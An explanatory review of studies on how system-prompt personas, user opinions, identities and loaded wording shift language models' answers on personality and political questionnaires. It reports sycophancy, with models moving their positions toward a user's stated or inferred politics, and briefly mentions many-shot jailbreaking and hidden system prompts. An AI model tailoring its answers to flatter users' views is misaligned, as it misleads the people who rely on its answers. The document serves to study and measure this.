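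| Model | Mean baseline | Upward index, all four groups | Upward index, personality | Downward index, personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Granite 7B | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Granite 13B | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3 medium | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

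Every model moved further down than up on personality. Miehling and colleagues conclude that steerability is asymmetric and that current models resist being steered in some directions. But the baselines are all well above the midpoint, which left much more room below than above. Llama 3 8B had on average about 0.25 of the scale above its baseline and 0.75 below. Averaged over the four groups, it moved 0.22 up and 0.56 down, or close to 90% of the room above and 75% of the room below. These percentages are rough because the two sets of averages weight the traits differently, but they suggest that unequal room could account for this model's whole asymmetry. Granite 13B, which moved 0.12 up and 0.15 down, also used a larger share of its upward room. Granite 7B, which moved 0.05 up and 0.16 down, did not, so it may really have been harder to push up.

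The researchers also plotted each index against the steering budget. These *steerability curves* generally rise and then flatten, and in the more advanced models they rise higher and flatten sooner. Miehling and colleagues suggest that a better model infers the intended behavior from fewer statements, which makes the later ones redundant. The curve would also flatten if the model's answers had already shifted as far as they could.

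Some curves also turn back down, most clearly for Phi-3 medium, meaning that further statements made the model less steered. Miehling and colleagues guess that a defence against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, also weakens steering because long lists of principles resemble the attack. They did not test this.

A flat curve near zero can also occur because a model is not answering the questions meaningfully. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) used the same kind of persona prompt with a Norwegian moral questionnaire. Personas greatly shifted the answers of the three models that passed an attention check, but did not shift the answers of the models that failed it. For the models that failed, this explanation is more likely than that they were unsteerable.

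### Asymmetry when the room is equal

Researchers can most clearly tell whether a model resists steering or just has little room to shift its answers when its baseline is near the middle of the range. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, using newer models including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. In one task, the model chooses which of two groups of people to save. The researchers ran each choice with no added cue, with a short cue favouring one group, and with the same cue reversed to favour the other.

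They measured steerability as the change in log-odds, and asymmetry as the difference between the changes in the two directions. Among conditions with a baseline not detectably different from 50–50, 44% showed a significant asymmetry on the rescue task and 39% on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Correcting for the number of tests lowers these rates to 43% and 29%. On a set of everyday dilemmas, the rate was only 9%, or 3% after correction. So some models are easier to steer in one direction than the other even when the baseline leaves equal room to move in both, but how often this happens depends heavily on the task.

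Researchers also need a signed measure to tell whether an answer moved toward the cue or away from it. Of the significant effects, 18% on the rescue task and 11% on BBQ went against the cue, and an unsigned distance would have counted them as successful steering.

Log-odds have no ceiling, and under the Bayesian account equal evidence changes them by equal amounts wherever the model starts. Applied to the model with a baseline of 0.8, they give a third verdict on the same two shifts:

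| Measure | From 0.8 up to 0.9 | From 0.8 down to 0.3 | Downward shift relative to upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability index | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 times |
| Share of available room | 50% | 62.5% | 1.25 times |
| Change in log-odds | 0.81 | 2.23 | 2.75 times |

The index is the right measure of how many answers will change. The share of available room is better for judging whether a model resists steering. Log-odds are suited to comparing the strength of two prompts, but they grow when a model's probabilities become more extreme. For instance, halving the temperature doubles every log-odds value and therefore every shift.

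This weakness matters when choosing between models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how changing one attribute in a persona shifts the log-odds of an answer, before and after post-training, in seven pairs of small open models. In a separate comparison with human surveys, the post-trained version always responded more strongly to personas, but choosing it could worsen the match with human answers. Adjusting the temperature removed most of the added mismatch, which suggests that much of it came from overconfidence, but did not correct cases where the model put the groups in the wrong order.

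A large shift may not be an accurate one, so it makes sense to report size and accuracy separately. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) does this for environmental attitudes, with one score for the distance from the baseline and another for the distance to the real group's position. Political tests of system prompts make the same distinction.

### Moving what nobody asked to move

Miehling and colleagues' benchmark steers and tests one trait at a time, and each statement is labeled for only one trait. If a prompt meant to make a model more agreeable also made it more deferential to authority, the agreeableness index would not reflect the added deference. Detecting such *side effects* requires measuring several traits at once.

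Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, do this for a different task, rewriting a text on request. They score every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas rather than a judge. The original text, the requested text and the model's rewrite then become three points in a four-dimensional space. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance from the rewrite to the request. It has two parts:

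miscalibration = error along the requested direction / length of the requested move

side effects = error at right angles to the requested direction / length of the actual move

Suppose someone has a text with a reading difficulty of 0.4 and a formality of 0.5, and asks a model to raise the difficulty to 0.8 without changing the formality. The model produces a text with a difficulty of 0.7 and a formality of 0.7. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, because the model fell short by a quarter of the requested change in difficulty. The text actually moved a distance of √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36, so the side effects, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, are 0.2 / 0.36 = 0.55. A model that returned the text unchanged would have a miscalibration of 1 and no side effects.

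The main test paired each of 64 texts with 32 requests. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the levels at random. Larger models were better calibrated, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects barely improved, and the best median was 0.718, also from Llama 3.3 70B. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models of the time showed the same pattern.

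Some of these side effects match patterns common in ordinary prose. When asked to change only reading difficulty, Llama 3.3 70B also made the text more formal. Its median error was 0.535 on requests to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions, and 0.404 on requests to move them in the same direction. More detailed prompts improved calibration, but the side effects remained severe. Taking the best of several attempts helped more. The best of four attempts by Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The smaller model could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did, and each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

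The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, with the steering error as the penalty. To keep the problem simple they used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of the two. These are average scores, so they are not comparable with the medians above:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
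| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| After training on side effects alone | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the error by more than half, almost entirely through better calibration. Side effects rose slightly, but the untrained model's figure was misleadingly low because it had returned the text unchanged for 13% of the requests. Neither part of the error works as a training target by itself. The model in the last row, trained only to avoid side effects, nearly eliminated them, but its miscalibration was worse than if it had left every text unchanged.

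Chang and colleagues also report that training narrowed the gap in side effects from 0.114 to 0.005 between requests that move both attributes in the same direction and requests that move them in opposite directions. The gap narrowed mainly because side effects on the easier, same-direction requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Those on the opposite-direction requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

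Even fixed formulas can mislead. In one case, the trained model made a news story less formal by adding filler and slang such as "totally getting roasted". Few readers would call the new version harder, but its reading-difficulty score rose by almost three school grades. The formula depends partly on sentence length, and the average sentence had grown from 23 to 33 words.

### Yes/no answers and free text

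Opinions can't be measured by counting words, so a person or another model has to score free-form answers. Miehling and colleagues used yes/no questions to avoid a judge model, whose biases would be hard to separate from those of the model under test. Fixed options are also cheap to run and easy to compare with surveys. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues that fixed options suppress unexpected topics and minority viewpoints, but found that only 21% of the social simulation studies it examined included any open text.

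Steering prompts can also make a model take a position when it otherwise wouldn't. On the yes/no questions, Llama 3 8B had a baseline agreeableness of 0.978. When Miehling and colleagues asked it in an open-ended question whether it often starts arguments with people, it replied that it was a digital assistant without personal interactions or opinions. After one disagreeable principle was added to the system prompt, it answered that it loves "to stir the pot". The yes/no index falls from near the top of its scale. In free text, the model went from disclaiming a personality to acting one out, which is arguably a bigger change and a different kind of change from a move along that scale.

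As a compromise, researchers can let the model answer in its own words and classify the answer afterwards. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes one such method, which uses a second prompt to check whether the reply expresses a preference for exactly one of the survey's options. This allows for replies that fit none of the options, but researchers have to trust the classifier.

Free-text answers still show only what a model says, and a persona may change how a model describes itself more than how it behaves. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave models personas designed to raise traits such as agreeableness, then tested them with personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks. The questionnaire answers reliably showed whether a persona was present, but behaviour on the tasks mostly did not.

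## How far do system prompts move a model's political answers?

A paragraph-long persona in the system prompt can move a commercial model's answers from one side of a political questionnaire most of the way to the other. The most detailed evidence comes from Bućan and colleagues, who tested seven models from seven developers in May 2026. They used personas that were economically left, economically right, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, each at three intensities from moderate to hardline. The strongest left persona describes all wealth as structural theft, and the strongest authoritarian one includes the phrase "control as salvation". Each model answered 70 questions 10 times under each of the 12 personas and an unsteered baseline, for a total of 63,700 answers.

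The questions come from 8values, an online quiz similar to the Political Compass Test but with four axes. The main analysis uses two of them, each running from 0 to 100. On the economic axis 100 is furthest left, and on the society axis 0 stands for tradition and 100 for progress. A model's answers to all 70 questions thus become a point on a square. *Dispersion* is the average distance between a model's baseline point and its points under the 12 personas:

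dispersion = average over personas of √[ (economic shift)² + (society shift)² ]

Each data point is an average of ten runs. A persona that moves a model 30 points on one axis and 40 on the other counts as a 50-point shift. Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview had the highest dispersion (both 33.3), followed by GPT-5 (31.4), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29.2), Grok 4.3 (28.8), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (26.5) and DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 (24.0). The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap widely, so the exact order means little. A neutral persona of the same length as the hardline ones moved DeepSeek only about 4 points, so length alone does not explain these shifts.

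### Does the prompt matter more than the model?

Bućan and colleagues conclude that what the prompt contains matters more than which model receives it. They base this on the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely the scores are spread, which they divide among its sources. The prompt's share is

share of the prompt = variance of the average score under each prompt / variance of all scores

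and the model's share uses the average score of each model in the same way. The *interaction* is the part that arises because models respond differently to the same persona.

| Source of variance | Economic axis | Society axis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Interaction of the two | 8.4% | 5.1% |
| Remainder | about 1% | about 1% |

The interaction is three to seven times as large as the model's share, so these models differ mainly in how they respond to personas. The model's share can understate differences between baselines, because it depends on each model's average over all 13 conditions, and only one of those is the baseline. Two models with very different baselines would have similar averages if the personas moved both to the same positions.

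The researchers concede that the prompt's share is large partly because they wrote the personas to span the political range. They defend the model's small share as a real finding, because it would have been larger if the models' answers had not shifted with the prompt. This defence is only partly right, because the shares must add up to 100%, so a design that inflates one shrinks the others.

Suppose model A averages 60 on some axis and model B averages 50. The variance between the models is 25, because each lies 5 points from their common average. If one prompt raises both models' scores by 1 point and another lowers them by 1, the prompts add a variance of 1, and the model accounts for 25/26 of the total, or 96%. If the two prompts instead move the scores by 40 points each way, they add a variance of 1,600, and the model's share falls to under 2%, even though the models are still 10 points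 apart.

Real experiments have produced both halves of this example. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave seven models three political quizzes, each with ten different lead-ins such as "Give your verdict on the following proposition". They used no personas and left the statements themselves unchanged. One of the quizzes was 8values, which allows a direct comparison on its economic axis:

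| | Sakhawat and colleagues | Bućan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes in the prompt | Ten neutral lead-ins | Twelve personas and a baseline |
| Share of the prompt | 0.4% | 88.2% |
| Share of the model | 98.1% | 2.5% |

The model's share was at least 90% on eight of the nine axes in the three quizzes and 73% on the other, an authority axis. One outlier, Grok 4.1 Fast, contributed to these high shares. On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), it averaged +3.0, while the other six models averaged between −6.3 and −2.5. Changing the lead-in typically moved a model by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

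Bućan and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that the earlier study fixed the persona and varied the wording of the instrument, while they did the reverse. This is broadly right, though the earlier study varied even less than they suggest. Each percentage holds for the mix of prompts its study used, not for language models in general. The gap between baselines matters to someone choosing a model for an application without a persona, while someone worried about what a platform could do through a hidden system prompt needs to know how far personas can shift a model's answers. Neither team sampled the system prompts that companies actually use, so the percentage for ordinary chatbots is unknown.

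### Distance travelled and distance remaining

Models can seem easier to push to the right than to the left. Whether they are depends on what one measures. *Displacement* is how far the answers moved from the baseline, and *proximity* is how close they came to the position that the persona represents, in this case the end of the relevant axis. These are the averages for the four hardline personas:

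| Hardline persona | Displacement | Distance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

The right-wing persona moved models much further than the left-wing one but left them slightly further from its target. Bućan and colleagues attribute the longer move to the models' off-centre baseline, which left more room to move right than left. Without a persona, six of the seven models were left of centre on economics, and Grok 4.3 was slightly right of centre at 45.8. If the average economic baseline were 60, for example, each persona would have moved the models about 80% of the way to its target.

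This is convincing for economics but less so for authority, because the authoritarian persona moved the models further than the libertarian one and also left them closer to its target. The society axis is a poor test, since a libertarian has no particular reason to be a progressive. The quiz's government axis, which runs from authority (0) to liberty (100), suits these personas better. The average baseline there was about 56. The authoritarian persona lowered the average score by 49.9 points, roughly 89% of the room below the baseline, and the libertarian persona raised it by 29.3 points, roughly 67% of the room above.

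The difference is much larger than geometry alone would predict. The researchers say the personas differed in how far they moved the answers, not in whether the models complied, since every persona moved the answers in the intended direction. But a model can comply to different degrees. The models may follow authoritarian personas more fully, or the libertarian persona may be written less forcefully, since a shared template and similar length don't guarantee equal force.

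Older open models show a similar asymmetry. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven of them take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, then repeated the test with "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to every description. On scales from −10 to +10, the right-authoritarian label moved Llama 3.1 70B 4.7 points to the right and 7.2 toward authority, while the left-libertarian label moved it 1.0 to the left and 1.9 toward liberty. Some asymmetry was inevitable because most answers began in the left-libertarian quadrant, with more room to move right and toward authority. But even a baseline halfway to the left-libertarian corner would leave only three times as much room in that direction, and the right-authoritarian shifts were about four times as large.

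### When a stronger persona does less

A stronger persona does not always shift a model's answers further. On the economic axis, five of the seven commercial models gave less left-wing answers under the hardline left persona than under the middle version. Three of those five (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3) also moved less across both axes combined. The other two, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6, moved further overall because their answers on society shifted more.

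In the worked example of a model with two characters, repeated evidence makes the answers level off but never reverse, so a reversal needs another explanation. Bućan and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models resist extreme prompts, or that the prompts push models outside the range they learned in training. They also argue that the reversal is evidence against pure sycophancy, because a model that only mirrored the prompt would become more extreme whenever the prompt did.

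The models' apparent resistance may instead come from how the quiz is scored, a possibility the researchers leave open. A model faithfully playing a revolutionary who wants to abolish private companies might reject a statement in favour of regulating them, and the scoring would probably count that as a move to the right. The hardline left persona had already brought the models within 8 points of the end of the axis, where a few such answers could turn a small shift left into a small shift right.

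Personas also made the models take sides. At baseline, the models chose "neutral" for 37.9% of answers on average, compared with 1.9% under the hardline left persona and less than 1% under the libertarian and authoritarian ones. The baseline share ranged from 6.4% for Gemini to 81.6% for Qwen3.6, so a persona mostly replaces opinions that Gemini already expresses, while it gives Qwen opinions on questions where it had expressed none. That could help explain why Qwen has one of the highest dispersions and Gemini one of the lowest, though seven models are too few to tell.

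### Different models, similar changes

Each persona mostly shifted different models' answers on the same questions. Coordinates alone cannot show this, because each one summarises many answers and two models could reach the same point by shifting on different questions. Bućan and colleagues therefore calculated how far each persona moved a model's average answer to every question, ranked the 70 shifts for each model, and compared the rankings. Between pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81 for the hardline right persona, 0.79 for the authoritarian, 0.73 for the left and 0.66 for the libertarian. Randomly shuffling the questions rarely gave an average above 0.05. Under the authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three-quarters of the questions.

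Agreement also increased with the intensity of the persona. For the authoritarian personas, it rose from 0.46 at the moderate level to 0.77 and then 0.79 at the next two levels. Milder personas evidently leave more open to interpretation.

Any competent readers would show some of this correlation. Two actors given the same description of a hardline authoritarian would also change their answers about policing more than their answers about trade. The models' similar baselines add to the effect, because all of them have little room to move on questions where they already agree with the persona. Shuffling the questions removes both causes, so the test is easy to pass. The correlations are good evidence that models draw similar conclusions from a political description, but poor evidence of anything more specific, such as shared training data, and the researchers do not claim otherwise.

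### Combinations that models rarely reach

Each of the 12 personas takes a stand on one axis. Bućan and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments, using personas that take a stand on two axes, to see whether models could combine positions freely. Four of these personas pair left or right economics with liberty or authority, and the other four pair left or right economics with progress or tradition. For each set of four, the researchers joined a model's average positions into a quadrilateral and calculated what they call coverage, the quadrilateral's area as a percentage of the whole square.

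| Model | Dispersion in the main study | Coverage, economics and government | Coverage, economics and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.3 | 30.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.3 | 38.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 33.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.8 | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 | 24.0 | 14.5% | 10.6% |

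Claude and Grok have almost the same dispersion, but Grok covers two to three times the area. (Area grows with the square of distance, so Grok's reach is about one and a half times Claude's.) Testing one position at a time would make the two models look about equally steerable.

All seven models came closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the left-traditional and right-progressive ones, by 5.8 to 12.9 points. With economics and government, six of the seven came closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners, and only Grok came about equally close to the corners. The right-authoritarian persona in that set contains nothing about tradition, yet it moved every model to the traditional side of the society axis. Chang and colleagues measured this kind of side effect in rewritten texts.

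Models may have learned from their training data which views usually go together. But many of the quiz's statements also count toward more than one axis, which makes some combinations of scores hard to reach however a model answers. The two experiments cannot separate these causes.

A second questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, shows the same difficulty more clearly. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026) used it to test eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with a persona for each quadrant. It measured how often answers fell on the persona's side, where 50% is chance. Under the authoritarian-left persona, seven of the models averaged 74% on economic statements but 48% on social ones, so they adopted the left-wing part of the persona and ignored the authoritarian part. Yet Gemma 3 27B can give authoritarian answers. It did so on 81% of the social statements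 under the authoritarian-*right* persona, compared with 53% under the authoritarian-left one. There were almost no refusals. In one reply, the model rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation.

A finding by Sakhawat and colleagues suggests that much of the problem lies in the test. Across the models they examined, scores on the social axis of the Political Compass Test had almost no correlation (0.03) with a separate measure of authority, but a strong one (0.72) with a measure of cultural progressivism. If the "authoritarian" end of the axis largely means traditional morality, we shouldn't expect a model playing a communist official to score there. In the experiment with economics and government, where 8values measures authority on a separate axis, four of the seven commercial models reached the left-authoritarian quadrant when given a persona that called for it.

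Labels can also fail because of their wording. With the label "left-libertarian", three of the four small models in the study by Bernardelle and colleagues moved to the right on economics. Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.8 points to the right, compared with 1.6 points with the label "right-authoritarian". In American usage, "libertarian" usually means a supporter of free markets, and the small models may have given that word more weight than "left". The study did not test this explanation, but all three models with at least 70 billion parameters moved left as intended.

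### Larger models and richer personas

Personas generally shift the answers of larger models further. In one part of their study, Bernardelle and colleagues gave models personas without political labels, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a historian of Turkish journalism, and measured how much of the political compass the answers covered. Coverage rose from 14% to 37% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and from 35% to 49% between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Because the personas do not represent any real population, these figures measure the possible range of a model's answers but not how well it imitates the public.

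*Navigating the digital spectrum* finds the same trend with explicitly political personas. It averages over 300 versions of each test, which differ in language, instructions, answer format and the wording of the persona. Under the libertarian-left persona, the share of social answers pointing in the right direction rose with each size of Gemma 3:

| Gemma 3 model | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
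| Social answers in the requested direction | 50% | 63% | 89% | 94% |

The smallest model scored 50% on both axes with every persona and with none. Its answers did not vary consistently with what the statements said, so its position near the centre of the compass does not make it a centrist. At the other extreme, a free-market persona moved Gemma 3 12B from −2.73 to +6.94 on the economic axis, and a Marxist persona moved it to −7.42. Changing the language of the test typically shifted scores by only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

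The study also compared short labels with descriptions, several sentences long, of a persona's principles. The longer descriptions pushed economic answers closer to the extremes in the larger models but made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion weights. The small models were apparently not capable enough to apply a description to 62 different statements, although they had more to gain from an explanation because they contain less information about ideologies. Each family contains only four sizes, and developers may train their small and large models differently, so size may not be the only cause.

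A centrist persona cut the share of Gemma 3 27B's economic answers that strongly agreed or strongly disagreed from 61% to 21%. But 64% of the answers were still left-leaning, compared with 71% at baseline. The model expressed much the same views more mildly, which brought its score closer to the centre without making its answers balanced.

### Beyond the questionnaire

Changing a model's answers on a political quiz does not necessarily change its work on other tasks to the same degree. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, personas shifted quiz scores by several points, but the assigned ideology typically changed the average probability of calling a text hateful by only 0.02 to 0.14. Sakhawat and colleagues asked 26 models to rate the slant of news articles and found no significant relation between a model's quiz position and its errors, although a weak relation could easily go undetected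 with so few models.

Some models also resist personas when the questions concern particular actions. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (March 2026), each scenario describes a government restricting a right, sometimes during an emergency. GPT-4.1 grades the model's one-paragraph response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). A one-sentence system prompt assigns the model the persona of a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority, and steerability is the difference between the average grades under the two prompts.

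In English, the difference averaged 3.10 out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 without a system prompt and close to 5 when prompted to act as a defender of government authority, which means it endorsed nearly every restriction. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 2.4 under the same prompt and moved the least of all the models.

Claude resisted steering less in Romanian and Chinese, the other two languages in this comparison, than in English. Most models, by contrast, were most steerable in English. The researchers suggest that Claude's safety training in English may not carry over fully to other languages. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model, and the researchers used machine translation for both the scenarios and the replies.

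By contrast, all seven models in the study by Bućan and colleagues, including the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, crossed to the authoritarian side of the government axis under the hardline persona. That persona was far longer than one sentence, the statements were abstract, and the model had to reply with a single label. A model that can write a paragraph can attach conditions when it endorses a restriction, or argue for government authority and still reject the measure.

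## Can context change answers without telling the model what to say?

Most chatbot prompts, unlike persona prompts, do not ask the model to adopt an outlook. They can still change its answer when the user mentions an opinion or personal detail, picks a loaded word over a plainer one, or pastes in a long document before asking a question. It is harder to tell why the answer changed, because the model may be flattering the user, making sensible use of new information, or reacting to an accident of wording.

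### A user's stated opinion

Research on sycophancy began with opinions that users state outright. Perez and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions written by other models and found that the tested models repeatedly agreed with the user's preferred answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also found evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make this tendency worse. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) credits Sharma and colleagues (2024) with showing that assistants also adapt free-form answers to a user's stated views.

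In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested six systems in 7,500 conversations that resemble ordinary chat. A scripted user says hello, brings up a topic and gives a view on it over several turns. The view varies at random from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. The user then asks a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer, without hinting at a preferred answer. If a reply takes a position, two judge models score it from 0 to 10. A reply that describes both sides without endorsing either counts as a refusal.

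The topics include abortion, climate change and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. The shifts below are fitted differences between users at the two ends of the range, among answers that took a position:

| Assistant | Refusals, abortion | Shift, abortion | Refusals, pizza | Shift, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3.2 | 0% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 1.2 | 1% | 3.8 |
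| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 2.9 | 1% | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6.1 | 6% | 6.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 1.7 | 58% | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | no answers | 27% | 7.6 |

Every assistant moved toward the user's side about pineapple on pizza. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a policy rather than a missing ability. This is convincing for Gemma, which never took a position on abortion but readily took the user's side on pineapple. The data fit two of the paper's other generalisations less well. It says that refusals about pizza were close to zero, but they were not for Mistral or Gemma. It also says that the systems most reticent about politics accommodated most on pizza, but Claude refused 92% of the time on abortion and moved less on pizza than any system except Mistral. It is also debatable whether agreeing about a topping is sycophancy, since it may be reasonable to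 give someone who has just said they dislike pineapple an answer that suits them.

GPT-5.5 was the only system that took a position on abortion in nearly all of its answers, and that position shifted with the user's politics. It averaged 8.4 (close to legal in all cases) with strongly liberal users, 4.8 with strongly conservative users and 6.8 with users who had revealed nothing. The other systems took a position so rarely that which users received one matters as much as what the position was. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else, a difference that disappears if an audit scores refusals as neutral.

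Scoring refusals at the midpoint would also have hidden most of a change in Grok. In February 2026, Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, but by July Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Under that scoring, Grok's average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72.

Users' opinions had much less effect on questions with a settled answer. Every system condemned Nazism to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, four of the six gave nearly the same answer to strong sceptics as to people who strongly accept the evidence. Grok was the main exception. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, it fell from 9.6 with no earlier conversation to 6.8 with strong sceptics. It averaged 8.4 with users who strongly accept the evidence, so accommodating sceptics cannot explain the whole drop, and something else about the earlier conversation seems to have lowered the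 score.

### A user's identity

At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked about gun control for the first time. Only Grok's answers to this question followed the user's view on abortion. To shift this way, a model has to infer what else such a person believes, and a description of the user can prompt the same inference without stating any opinion.

Fu and colleagues separated the two cues in 13 models. Each model commented on a short news item that contained evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position. In some runs, the user added a first-person opinion that argued for one side using facts already in the item. In others, the system prompt included a profile of the user, based on one of nine political types from a Pew Research Center classification of Americans. Other runs included both cues or neither. Three judge models scored the comments from −10 (left)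 to +10 (right). A model's susceptibility to a cue is the difference between the shift in its score under the right-leaning version of the cue and the shift under the left-leaning version.

The profile shifted all 13 models toward the politics of the type it described, and opinions shifted most of them. But the models that responded most to one cue tended to respond least to the other:

| Model | Susceptibility to identity | Susceptibility to opinion |
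|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across the models, the rank correlation between the two was −0.76. Thirteen models are too few to settle the exact order, but a test based only on stated opinions would have missed how strongly Kimi responds to identity. Kimi even moved against the opinions users expressed. It may have supplied the side of the argument the user had left out, though the study does not test this.

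These identity profiles are fairly explicit. One describes its group as older and Republican-aligned. The system prompt also says that the analysis is for this user, which a model could interpret as a request to tailor it. Placement in the prompt is less of a concern, because both effects remained when Fu and colleagues moved the profile to the user's message and the opinion to the system prompt for two of the models.

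Adding a second cue did little once the first had moved the answer. With both cues, the models' average shifts ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 points, while the separate shifts would have summed to 6.6 to 10.5. A more extreme profile did not always have a larger effect. Six of the models moved less to the right for the most right-wing type than for the second most right-wing type. Similarly, some models moved less under hardline personas than under milder ones.

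The effect of a profile is also harder to see than the effect of an opinion. The judges marked 18% of the baseline comments as treating one position as the only defensible one. This rose to 38% after an opinion and 30% after a profile. A comment may therefore still look balanced when the user's background has shifted the answer.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues provide a better test of which parts of a biography matter. Their experiment, POLI-SHIFT, takes its baseline questions from US, UK and Australian national election surveys, which avoid openly partisan wording. It covers ten topics and ten models, and scores answers on a five-point scale where higher numbers are closer to a designated "pro" side. One of its three treatments puts a biography before the baseline questions. The 2,700 biographies combine different political ideologies, races, genders, ages and education levels.

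Stated ideology had by far the largest effect. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In the open models, ideology accounted for 12 to 37% of the variance left over after the other factors, and no other attribute accounted for more than 2%. This suggests that the profiles used by Fu and colleagues also shift answers mainly through the politics they mention.

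Refusals limit the comparison between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biography prompts, and fewer for conservative users than for liberal ones, so the researchers left it out of this analysis.

### Loaded words and built-in premises

The other two POLI-SHIFT treatments put the political signal in the question and give no information about the user. For contested terminology, the researchers wrote each question in two versions that differ only in a charged word or phrase, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". For premise framing, they wrote separate items with opposing assumptions. One item on immigration might mention pressure on public services, and another might mention economic growth. The models answered by multiple choice and in free text, five times each.

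Changing only the terminology moved every model's answers in the expected direction. The average gap between the two versions was 0.74 points, though it varied widely between models. Changing the term reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Most of the reversals in the closed models came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of its multiple-choice pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini did so in less than 1%. The average gap was larger for the war in Gaza (1.10 points) than for immigration (0.28).

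Some of these reversals may be chance, because repeated runs of the same prompt also sometimes contradicted each other. The free-text rate is uncertain too, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% for the open models depending on which judge model scores the replies. The average gap is more reliable, because random variation would push answers toward the side the wording favors about as often as away from it, and so could not produce a gap in the same direction for all ten models.

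Premises had a larger average effect, 1.14 points, but the multiple-choice part of this figure is hard to interpret. In that part, the model rates its agreement with a statement, and the researchers reverse the score for "anti" statements. Suppose a model agrees both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy. It scores 2 on the first statement, after reversal, and 4 on the second. This counts as a two-point premise effect, although the two beliefs are compatible and the statements may not have changed the model's views. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore describe this result as a difference in agreement, not an isolated change in policy stance.

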